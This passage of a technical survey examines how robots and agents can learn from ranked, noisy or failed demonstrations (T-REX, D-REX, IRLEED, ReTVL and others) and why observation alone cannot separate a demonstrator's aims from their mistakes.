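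After training, the researchers run each failed recording through the network with its own numbers, then again with the numbers of each success. They add up the differences between the attention patterns and rank the failures by the total. A low total suggests a near miss, which differs from a success only in some small detail. They then train again on all 50 successes and the 10 failures with the lowest totals. When the robot acts, the system finds the successful demonstration whose first camera image most resembles the current scene and uses that demonstration's numbers.

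The researchers compared this selection with random groups of 10 failures and with groups from the middle and top of the ranking. They report that failures improved their method's success rate and that the ranking identified useful ones. The evidence comes from one simulated task, and all the failures came from the same small collection.

Selecting near misses fits Xie and colleagues' observation that honest failures often go wrong only at the end. It could also remove staged failures in which the operator made no real attempt to lift the cube. It might not remove a convincing imitation of a near miss, which could have the same attention pattern as an honest one. If the operator's usual mistake is to approach the cube from the wrong side, the selection may also discard the failures that show this mistake, because those failures look least like a success.

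## Can a learner do better than the demonstrations without being told the goal?

Labelling demonstrations as successes or failures gives only two grades. If four throws all miss, they get the same label, even though anyone watching could say which came closest. Ranking the demonstrations records such differences, and the person ranking them doesn't have to write a reward function or be able to perform the task.

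*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. Earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods search for a reward that makes the demonstrations look close to optimal. T-REX instead searches for a reward that explains why one demonstration ranks above another. A learner that optimises this reward may do much better than the best demonstration, even if all the demonstrations are poor.

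### How T-REX learns from a ranking

In T-REX, a neural network assigns a reward $\hat r(s)$ to each state, and a trajectory's total is $\hat R(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} \hat r(s)$. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}},$$

where $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ means that $\tau_j$ ranks higher. The fraction is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational judge with this reward would prefer the higher-ranked trajectory. Once the network has learned a reward, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm optimises it. The first step needs only the states, so the demonstrations can be videos with no record of the demonstrator's actions.

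For the thrower who hits 3 times in 10, maximum-entropy IRL gave a hit a reward 0.85 lower than a miss. If someone then ranks one hit above one miss, the loss for that pair is $\log(1 + e^{-(r_h - r_m)})$, which is 1.21 when the reward difference $r_h - r_m$ is −0.85 and 0.13 when it is +2. Training therefore pushes the difference above zero, and a robot that optimises the reward always hits. Ranking all ten throws gives 21 pairs of a hit and a miss, and every pair favours hits, so the demonstrator's miss rate and the number of ways to miss no longer affect which outcome gets the higher reward.

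With only two outcomes, though, a single comparison is enough to identify the whole goal, just as the designer's labels were for Syed and Schapire's method. A harder test is the thrower whose four throws all fell short, at 86, 89, 91 and 94 degrees per second, when a hit needed 97 to 103. Someone who ranks these throws by how close they came will put the fastest first. A reward that rises with speed fits this ranking, but a robot that optimises it will throw at the arm's maximum of 200 and overshoot. A reward based on the distance between the ball and the basket fits equally well and leads to a hit. The ranking shows that faster throws were better but not how fast is too fast, so whether the robot hits the basket depends on which of these rewards the network happens to learn.

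#### Training on fragments

Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train a large network. Brown and colleagues therefore cut the trajectories into fragments and gave each fragment the rank of the demonstration it came from. For the locomotion tasks, they used 5,000 random pairs of 50-step fragments.

Some of these labels are wrong, because a good demonstration can contain a bad stretch. If a failed attempt and a successful one begin the same way, comparing their beginnings is meaningless but does little harm, because the increase in reward for one cancels the decrease for the other when the states are the same. Over many pairs, the reward should come to depend on the parts that differ, if the demonstrations are varied enough.

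For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues required the fragment from the better demonstration to start no earlier than the one from the worse demonstration. This encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses, which helps when later states are better.

### Results with programs and people as demonstrators

The locomotion tests used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, which had to move forward as fast as possible without falling over. To produce the demonstrations, Brown and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward, saved copies of it at regular intervals during training, and recorded a run of each copy. They ranked the runs by true score rather than by human judgment, so the rankings contained no mistakes.

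They then gave T-REX only the worst runs. The table shows the distance travelled. BCO is a form of behavioural cloning that works without recorded actions, and GAIL, from an earlier section, rewards a robot for being hard to distinguish from the demonstrator.

| Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
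| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. With Hopper, it twice came close to the 15.9 reached by a policy trained on the true reward. It did badly with Ant, where a policy trained on the true reward reached 182. With the worst 12 runs, it beat the best Ant demonstration but walked only a very short way, and with the worst 40 it fell far below the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues also supplemented the learned reward with a standard penalty for using large forces at the joints, though the penalty alone did not make the robots walk.

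For the Atari games, they again recorded 12 runs from partly trained programs and hid the score and number of lives from the reward network. They trained T-REX once with the true ranking and once with rankings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers watched pairs of videos with a short description of the game's aim and chose the better player. Six workers judged each pair, and the most common answer became the label.

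| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Accuracy of human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 79.6% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80.4% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 84.7% |

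T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games with the true ranking and in five with human rankings. These scores are the best of three training runs, which overstates its performance, because a user without access to the true score couldn't tell which run to keep.

Ranking accuracy doesn't predict the results well. Performance improved on Beam Rider with 63% accuracy but got worse on Pong with 80%. In the throwing example, a judge who gets 63% of comparisons right would still produce a positive inferred difference, $\ln(0.63/0.37) \approx +0.53$, because random errors weaken the signal without reversing it. A reward network for a video game must also learn from images what the better player is doing, and the errors can make that impossible. In a more controlled test with Hopper, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring runs in the ranking and found that T-REX tolerated errors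 in up to about 15% of the pairs.

The very high Q*bert scores don't show that T-REX inferred the demonstrator's goal. Its predicted rewards matched the true scores poorly in that game. When T-REX was given the true ranking of the demonstrations, the trained policy found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed.

Human demonstrations gave more mixed results. Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings of novice players for each of five games and ranked them by true score. T-REX beat the best novice at Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best novice at Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600) and Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360). Those two games and Hero, where T-REX also failed, involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several objectives.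 None of these tests combined human demonstrations with human rankings, both of which a person teaching a household robot would have to supply.

In one variation, Brown and colleagues ordered the locomotion runs by when the program had produced them, so nobody had to rank them. This assumed that later attempts were better, and the results were similar to those from the true ranking in most cases. Grollman and Billard's golf experiments suggest that the order of human attempts is informative too, since the last failure was usually the best place to start searching. The assumption that later attempts are better would fail if a person practised the same mistake or got tired.

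### Making a ranking by adding noise

Rankings take work, and old recordings often have none. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proposed a way to produce them automatically, called D-REX:

1. Train a behavioural clone on the unranked demonstrations.
2. Run the clone several times at each of several noise levels. At noise level $\eta$, it takes a random action with probability $\eta$ and its own choice otherwise.
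3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Give the ranked runs to T-REX and optimise the reward it learns.

If a robot walks clumsily and random actions make it fall over, ranking the clumsy walk above the falls shows that staying upright and moving forward are good. The robot can then try to do more of both than the demonstrator did. Brown and colleagues explain that features common in the runs without noise probably raise the true reward, while those common in noisy runs probably lower it.

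They also derive a condition under which any learned reward is guaranteed to produce better behaviour than the demonstrations. In the notation used earlier,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{demo}}) \ >\ \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learner's feature expectations are from those of the best policy, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the second term is already 2. A learner is therefore most likely to beat a demonstrator who is far from optimal, and even small errors in the reward can keep it from beating a good one.

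Comparisons reduce those errors. If they are random, each one rules out about half of the remaining candidate rewards, so seven would eliminate more than 99% of the original candidates. But the comparisons in D-REX aren't random, because they all involve the same clone and noisier versions of it. They may therefore leave many candidates that a more varied set would rule out.

#### What happens if noise improves the behaviour

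D-REX depends on the clone being clearly better than random behaviour, so that more noise makes it worse. Brown and colleagues' own analysis shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the clone picks the right action with probability $q$ and there are $n$ actions to choose from, only one of them right. At noise level $\eta$, the probability of a wrong action is

$$p(\eta) = (1-q)(1-\eta) + \eta\,\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

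Each unit of noise changes the chance of a mistake by $q - 1/n$, where $q$ is the clone's chance of being right and $1/n$ is a random choice's. Noise therefore adds mistakes only if $q > 1/n$. Brown and colleagues treat $n$ as large, so any clone that is sometimes right meets this condition.

The clone of the thrower who hits 30% of the time fails the test if there are only two actions, a hit and a miss. It misses 70% of the time without noise but only 50% when it acts at random. D-REX still ranks the clone's own throws higher. If it compares only these two noise levels, then among the pairs with different outcomes, the higher-ranked throw is the miss in 70% and the hit in 30%. The fitted reward for a hit minus that for a miss is therefore $\ln(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$, the same wrong answer that maximum-entropy IRL gave.

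If the actions are speeds, random throws hit only 3% of the time, noise does make the clone worse, and the fitted difference is +2.6, again the same as with maximum-entropy IRL. For a single throw, then, automatically ranking demonstrations above random behaviour adds nothing to what the older method could infer. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the connection, describing some earlier methods that compared demonstrations with random trajectories as special cases of D-REX. D-REX can add more in longer tasks, where intermediate levels of noise show behaviour getting gradually worse.

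A demonstrator who fails consistently is more of a problem. The person who always throws too softly never hits, so neither does a clone of those throws, and any random throw that does hit comes from a noisy run with a low rank. Giving partial credit for near misses makes the ranking correct, because throws at speeds around 90 land closer to the basket than throws at random speeds. But the robot still doesn't learn to throw harder, because the throws without noise cluster around 90, random ones fall on both sides of that, and the simplest reward that fits the ranking is highest around 90. Whatever the demonstrator does every time is more common in the runs without noise, so a consistent mistake can look like part of the goal.

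The experiments didn't test this situation. Brown and colleagues took their demonstrations from partly trained programs chosen for being significantly better than random. Adding noise to those programs reduced their performance almost steadily. *Imitating the Imperfect*, a more recent paper on demonstrators of mixed skill, cautions that this pattern may not hold in more complex domains.

D-REX outperformed the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including both locomotion tasks. It scored 973 on HalfCheetah, compared with 188 for the best demonstration, and 2,072 on Hopper, compared with 1,168, although GAIL did better on Hopper with 2,700. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also trained a policy whose only reward was one point for every moment it stayed in the game.

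| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | One point per moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, an agent trained without demonstrations and rewarded only for surviving outscored the best demonstration. Outscoring the demonstrator in those games is therefore weak evidence that D-REX inferred the demonstrator's aim. The results in Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, because a player can survive there indefinitely by doing nothing.

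For the Atari games, D-REX also received four recordings in which the player did nothing, ranked last. Without them, the learned reward was often slightly positive for staying alive, and some policies earned that reward by staying at the start screen. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that adding the recordings builds in some knowledge of the task.

### Measuring how much damage the noise does

An automatic ranking records only the order of the runs, although the noise levels are known exactly. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show how this can distort the reward. Take three runs with increasing noise and learned total rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. Holding the first and last fixed, the ranking loss is lowest when

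$$r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_3}{2}.$$

The middle run ends up halfway between the others whether its noise level was 1% or 50%, even though a robot with 1% noise may behave almost perfectly and one with 50% may fall over immediately.

Chen and colleagues trained policies for ten games and locomotion tasks and measured their true scores as noise increased. The scores typically followed an S-shaped curve, staying high at first, dropping steeply and then levelling off. A four-parameter curve of this kind explained 99.6% of the variation on average, against 81.2% for the relationship that D-REX implies. But these policies were trained to be optimal, so the curve may not have the same shape when the demonstrator is failing.

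Their method, self-supervised reward regression, first applies an existing inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, AIRL, to the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. It then runs the policy at many noise levels and scores each run with the rough reward. It fits an S-shaped curve to those scores, which smooths out some of the errors, and trains a new reward so that each run's total matches the height of the curve at its noise level. Chen and colleagues also injected noise while training AIRL to make the rough reward more reliable for noisy behaviour.

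The new reward's correlation with the true one was 0.94 for HalfCheetah, 0.94 for Hopper and 0.97 for Ant, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for D-REX. (The paper's introduction gives D-REX 0.80 for Hopper, but that result used runs generated by AIRL instead of a behavioural clone.) Policies trained on the new rewards scored 2,853, 3,298 and 3,944, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. The best demonstrations scored between 1,085 and 1,253. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which a user can't do without knowing the true reward.

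They also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five demonstrations by hand. The demonstrated strokes were slow and barely cleared the net, so they were suboptimal rather than failed. The robot's successful returns were 32% faster and had more spin. Its success rate was 75%, compared with 20% for a policy trained with AIRL.

This method corrects the size of the differences between noise levels but may leave their direction wrong. The rough reward comes from an algorithm that treats the demonstrator as an expert. If the demonstrator always throws too softly, that reward will probably be highest for soft throws, so noise will appear harmful even where it makes a hit more likely. In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) identified two other weaknesses of random noise. The damage depends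 on whether the noise falls at a critical moment, and noisy versions of one policy cover only some of the ways to behave badly.

### Weighting demonstrators by their estimated skill

When demonstrations come from several people, a learner can also try to judge whom to trust. The simplest way is to weight each demonstration by a confidence score. Chen and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Wu and others that uses such scores with crowd-sourced demonstrations, but caution that the scores can be inaccurate.

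A weighted clone's hit rate depends heavily on the weights. In the example of the ten throws, giving each hit a weight of 0.9 and each miss a weight of 0.1 raises the clone's hit rate from 30% to $2.7/(2.7+0.7) = 79\%$. If the weights are instead based on how confident the thrower looked, they may be unrelated to whether the throw hit, in which case the clone will still hit about 30% of the time.

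Other methods use no scores and find the bad demonstrations by looking for ones that don't fit with the rest. Brown and colleagues point out in the T-REX paper that two such methods, from 2014 and 2019, need most of the demonstrations to come from experts. If most are bad, it is the good ones that don't fit with the rest.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, try to estimate skill and reward together, with neither scores nor a set of known experts. Their method, IRLEED, assumes that everyone pursues a shared reward with weights $\theta$, but that each person $i$ misjudges it by some amount $\epsilon_i$ and acts on it with precision $\beta_i$. In a single decision with features $f(a)$, this gives

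$$\pi_i(a) \ \propto\ e^{\,\beta_i(\theta + \epsilon_i)\cdot f(a)}.$$

A low $\beta_i$ describes the thrower with the unsteady hand, and a large $\epsilon_i$ describes the one who misjudged the distance. The algorithm compares each person's feature totals with what the model predicts for that person and uses the difference to correct that person's $\epsilon_i$. It also combines the differences across people to correct the shared weights, counting more precise people more heavily.

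Suppose three people throw, and they hit 30%, 80% and 90% of the time. With every precision fixed at 1, reward differences between a hit and a miss of −0.85, +1.39 and +2.20 would explain their throws. The data don't determine how much of each difference comes from the shared goal. The model could set $\theta$ to zero and attribute each difference entirely to that person's misjudgement. Beliaev and Pedarsani prevent this by penalising large deviations. With a small penalty on the squared deviations, the shared difference is the average of the three, +0.91, so a robot that optimises it always hits. If all three people hit 30% of the time, the shared difference is −0.85 and the robot always misses.

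IRLEED therefore replaces the assumption that all demonstrators are competent with the assumption that their mistakes differ enough to cancel out. The data must also record who gave each demonstration. Beliaev and Pedarsani don't guarantee that IRLEED recovers the true reward, and they note that several shared rewards can explain the same data.

Their main simulation suits this assumption. The demonstrators moved around a grid, and the researchers drew each one's misjudgements at random from a distribution centred on zero, so errors in opposite directions were equally likely. IRLEED improved on maximum-entropy IRL by 30.3% on average. A misunderstanding shared by all the demonstrators, such as thinking the basket was closer than it was, would be a much harder test.

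In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the demonstrators were imprecise and biased. IRLEED scored 28% more than the best of them when it practised in the simulator, and 34% more when it learned only from the recordings. IQ, the inverse reinforcement learning method that this version of IRLEED builds on, scored 32% and 19% less than the best demonstrator, respectively. When the demonstrators were good, IRLEED had no clear advantage.

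Two further tests mixed better and worse sources. Beliaev and Pedarsani added recordings of human players to those of an expert program, which raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Q*bert. The same additions raised IQ's scores very little. The human players were skilled, but their recordings differed from the program's in colour and frame rate, so the test partly measured how well each method handled mismatched data. In Hopper, IRLEED did better than IQ with a mixture of expert, mediocre and very bad demonstrations, but training on the expert demonstration alone gave better results still.

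### Grading parts of a demonstration

A single weight for a whole recording or person can't separate a good reach from the bad grasp that follows it. Several recent methods instead estimate the value of each moment. A common way to train the value model is to assume steady progress, so that a moment halfway through a successful recording gets a value of 0.5. If the operator fumbles the grasp at that point and tries again, the assigned value keeps rising through the fumble.

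Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, use the second attempt as evidence that something went wrong. Their method, ReTVL, needs someone to label each recording as a success or failure and to mark when the operator starts to correct a mistake. Near these marks, it replaces the steady-progress values with comparisons. It trains the model on these with the same kind of loss as T-REX, so that the value is higher shortly before the mistake, lowest when the correction begins, and higher again afterwards. Comparisons further from the mark count for less, because the exact start of a mistake is hard to identify.

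The robot then learns by weighted behavioural cloning. For each short sequence of actions, the method calculates the change in value $\Delta$ and converts it to a weight:

$$\alpha = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta - (\mu - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\ 0,\ 1\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes across the data, and "clip" limits the result to between 0 and 1. A sequence with an average improvement gets a weight of 0.5, and one that is two standard deviations worse gets 0. The robot mostly ignores the fumble but still learns the recovery.

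Qin and colleagues compared ReTVL with the value model from RECAP, the method behind π*0.6, a vision-language-action model that Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025. RECAP's value model learns from the number of steps remaining until success. In any successful recording, that number keeps falling, even during a fumble. The model can learn that fumbles are bad only by comparing recordings and finding that fumbles usually leave more steps to go. Qin and colleagues' version of the model valued the moments before a mistake more highly than the moments around the correction only 30% of the time, compared with 74% for ReTVL.

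They tested both value models with weighted cloning on a physical robot arm. Each value model learned from 30 annotated recordings per task, then scored 80 other recordings for the spoon task and 200 for each other task. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Task | Ordinary cloning | Weighted by RECAP's value model | Weighted by ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
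| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |

Across the four tasks, this is 33, 50 and 64 successes in 80 trials. Weighting clearly helped, and ReTVL beat RECAP's value model by only three or four trials on each task. The comparison doesn't measure π*0.6, because Qin and colleagues reimplemented only the value model and trained their own policies with it.

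ReTVL relies on operators noticing their mistakes. Grollman and Billard similarly assumed that people correct their failures. If an operator always grips a mug too close to the rim and never sees a reason to try again, there is no retry to mark, and the model treats that grip as ordinary progress.

In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the problem with each action in words instead of reducing it to a number. Each description covers how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. A program assembles the descriptions from prepared phrases, using measurements such as the distance to an object and whether the gripper is closed.

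A language model then learns from both expert and suboptimal demonstrations to predict the description from a state and an action. The robot's policy trains only on the expert demonstrations, with an additional loss. For each expert state, the policy proposes an action, and the language model calculates how likely the expert's description would be if the robot took it. The loss increases the further this likelihood falls below the likelihood for the expert's own action. The suboptimal demonstrations affect the policy only by teaching the language model to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

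Yang and colleagues report that their policies consistently outperformed earlier methods on eight tasks, including parking a car, inserting a peg and hammering a nail, and that the method still worked when the set of expert demonstrations was imperfect. But the method needs expert demonstrations, and someone has to write the rules behind the descriptions for each task. A rule that counts moving closer to the block as progress already gives the learner part of the goal.

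## Can a demonstrator's aims be told apart from their mistakes?

Suppose someone repeatedly throws a ball at a basket. Their arm is moving at about 90 degrees per second each time they release the ball, and every throw lands short. They may want the ball to go in but misjudge the distance, or they may want it to land where it does. The methods in the previous section needed extra information to distinguish these cases, such as a ranking or several demonstrators whose misjudgements cancel out. Demonstrations from one person who makes the same mistake every time don't provide that information.

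Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that watching a demonstrator, for however long, can't separate their aims from their mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The person's policy is then $\pi = p(R)$, and an observer sees only $\pi$. The proof assumes that the observer already knows $\pi$ and the environment perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

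For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The simplest one ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. Observation alone therefore excludes no reward at all. At least four explanations fit the short throws:

| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| The ball to land short | Competently |
| The ball to go in | Sensibly, but with a wrong idea of the distance |
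| The ball not to land short | By choosing whatever serves that aim worst |
| Nothing in particular | By throwing at 90 whatever the aim |

The third explanation negates both the planner and the reward in the first. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so a competent person behaves identically to someone who has the opposite aims and works against them with equal competence.

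Ng and Russell's feasible reward set was also ambiguous, but researchers can shrink it by watching an optimal demonstrator in many different environments. Changing the environment doesn't help here, because the competent person and the perverse one would both adjust to a moved basket and still make the same throws. The possible loss is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from work on corrupted reward signals to show that, for any policy a robot adopts, some reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Observation can't rule out that reward, because it doesn't rule out any.

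### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

The perverse thrower sounds far-fetched, and the usual way to dismiss far-fetched explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument has four steps:

1. A program that produces a planner and a reward needs only a little extra code to apply one to the other and produce the policy.
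2. A little more code turns the policy into a *degenerate* explanation. One combines the planner that always returns $\pi$ with a reward of zero. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
3. The degenerate explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest explanation that fits.
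4. The true explanation is longer, because it must also specify how far the person falls short of their aims in every situation, and the policy doesn't contain that information.

The third step can be proved if the programming language can express these operations briefly. This condition is needed because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the single character "0". The fourth is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's aims and errors would have to include the size of the effect for each product and perhaps each person.

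Even if the conjecture is false, adding minus signs to the true explanation produces a reversed one that is only slightly longer, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

### How far knowledge about people goes

People routinely work out what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that they can't have learned from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable aim or a mistake. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be.

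The very weak assumption that people usually choose actions that serve their aims at least moderately well rules out the strangest explanations, that the thrower is perverse or indifferent. The thrower might still want the ball to land short, or might be misjudging the distance. Most observers would choose the second explanation, because people who throw at baskets usually want the ball to go in. But this assumption about what people want supplies almost the entire reward function, so the throws add little, as was the case with the labels that the designer supplied to Syed and Schapire's algorithm.

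Knowledge about people is more useful when it concerns their mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Psychologists have found that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take, which favours the first explanation even if we don't know what this student wanted.

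Such knowledge is not enough when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A robot that relies on human judgement in such cases therefore depends on whose judgement it uses. The reply shows that everyday inference can work despite the impossibility theorem, but it doesn't give a programmer a complete list of assumptions to write down.

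### Modelling particular mistakes

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational. This assumption suits random errors, such as those of a thrower with an unsteady hand, but it leads the method to treat the same mistake repeated many times as a preference.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, add two kinds of systematic error to the Boltzmann model. One is false belief, which they represent as a probability distribution over possible states of the world. The other is time inconsistency, the tendency to make a plan and then abandon it. They model it with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where $k$ measures the person's impatience.

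In their example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut shop on the way. Wanting donuts doesn't explain her route, because another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started. Suppose instead that the cafe is worth 10 to her, a donut is worth 6, and $k = 1$. At first the donut shop is four steps away and the cafe six, so their discounted values are $6/5 = 1.2$ and $10/7 \approx 1.4$, and she heads for the cafe. Three steps later the values are $6/2 = 3$ and $10/4 = 2.5$, and she goes in for a donut. Evans and colleagues call someone who doesn't foresee this change *naive*. A *sophisticated* person with the same preferences foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

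The algorithm calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise, given the observed walks. In one test, the person chose donuts on two walks and the cafe on one. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could account for the cafe visit only as noise.

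A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than a coin toss, and it rises if the model's prior assumes that people are less noisy. Each additional kind of mistake the model considers also makes more explanations possible. For example, if a noodle shop on the longer route is closed and the walker may not know it, the detour could be an attempt to get noodles.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of such walks. People rated "giving in to temptation" highest for Alice's route and "avoiding temptation" highest for the detour, but they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. The experiment is evidence that the model captures a familiar way of explaining behaviour, but it can't show that the explanation is correct, because Alice is fictional and has no real preferences to check.

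### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody knows all the ways people go wrong, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself. They trained a neural network to predict the demonstrator's policy from an environment and a reward function. After training, the algorithm keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the predicted policy matches the observed one.

The impossibility theorem still applies if the network can learn any planner. Shah and colleagues first assume that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, since a perverse planner can be equally consistent, so they try two more assumptions. One is that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which they use to keep the learned planner near an optimal one. The other is that the researcher knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks.

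The second method works like calibrating an instrument. Suppose a researcher asks the thrower to aim at several marked targets, and every throw is 10 degrees per second too slow. If the thrower later throws at 90 degrees per second towards an unmarked target, the learner can infer that the target requires 100. This works only if the thrower makes the same error with the new target, and the researcher has to be sure that the thrower was aiming at the marked ones.

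Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated demonstrators who moved around a grid with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the planner gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network planned much less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss far outweighed the gain, even when the network trained on tasks with known rewards. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person therefore worked better. The 2019 comparison used one type of network, so a better learned planner could change the result, but it would still need one of the two additional assumptions.

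### A known bias can reveal more than perfect behaviour

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how much a learner could learn from a biased person if its model of the bias were exactly right. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control over random events, and calculated the probability the learner ended up assigning to the true reward.

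In small random environments, seven of the eight biases had at least one setting that made the person's behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. For example, a perfect thrower always hits, however much more a hit is worth than a miss. A Boltzmann-rational thrower hits 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 88% if it is 2, so a learner who knows how noisy this thrower is can work out the difference from how often they miss. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies the reward completely while perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about it.

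They found the same effect in a simulated driving task with four candidate rewards, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four rewards. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead merged if speed mattered little, but otherwise left the road to try to overtake. In the table, log loss measures how uncertain the learner remains about the true reward, and similarity compares the true reward with one inferred by a second method (1 is a perfect match).

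| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity to true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

Guessing among four equally likely rewards gives a log loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. The learner's loss was close to this for the most far-sighted driver, so it learned almost nothing about which reward that driver had. For the most short-sighted driver, its loss was about $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the same as if it had narrowed the four candidates to two.

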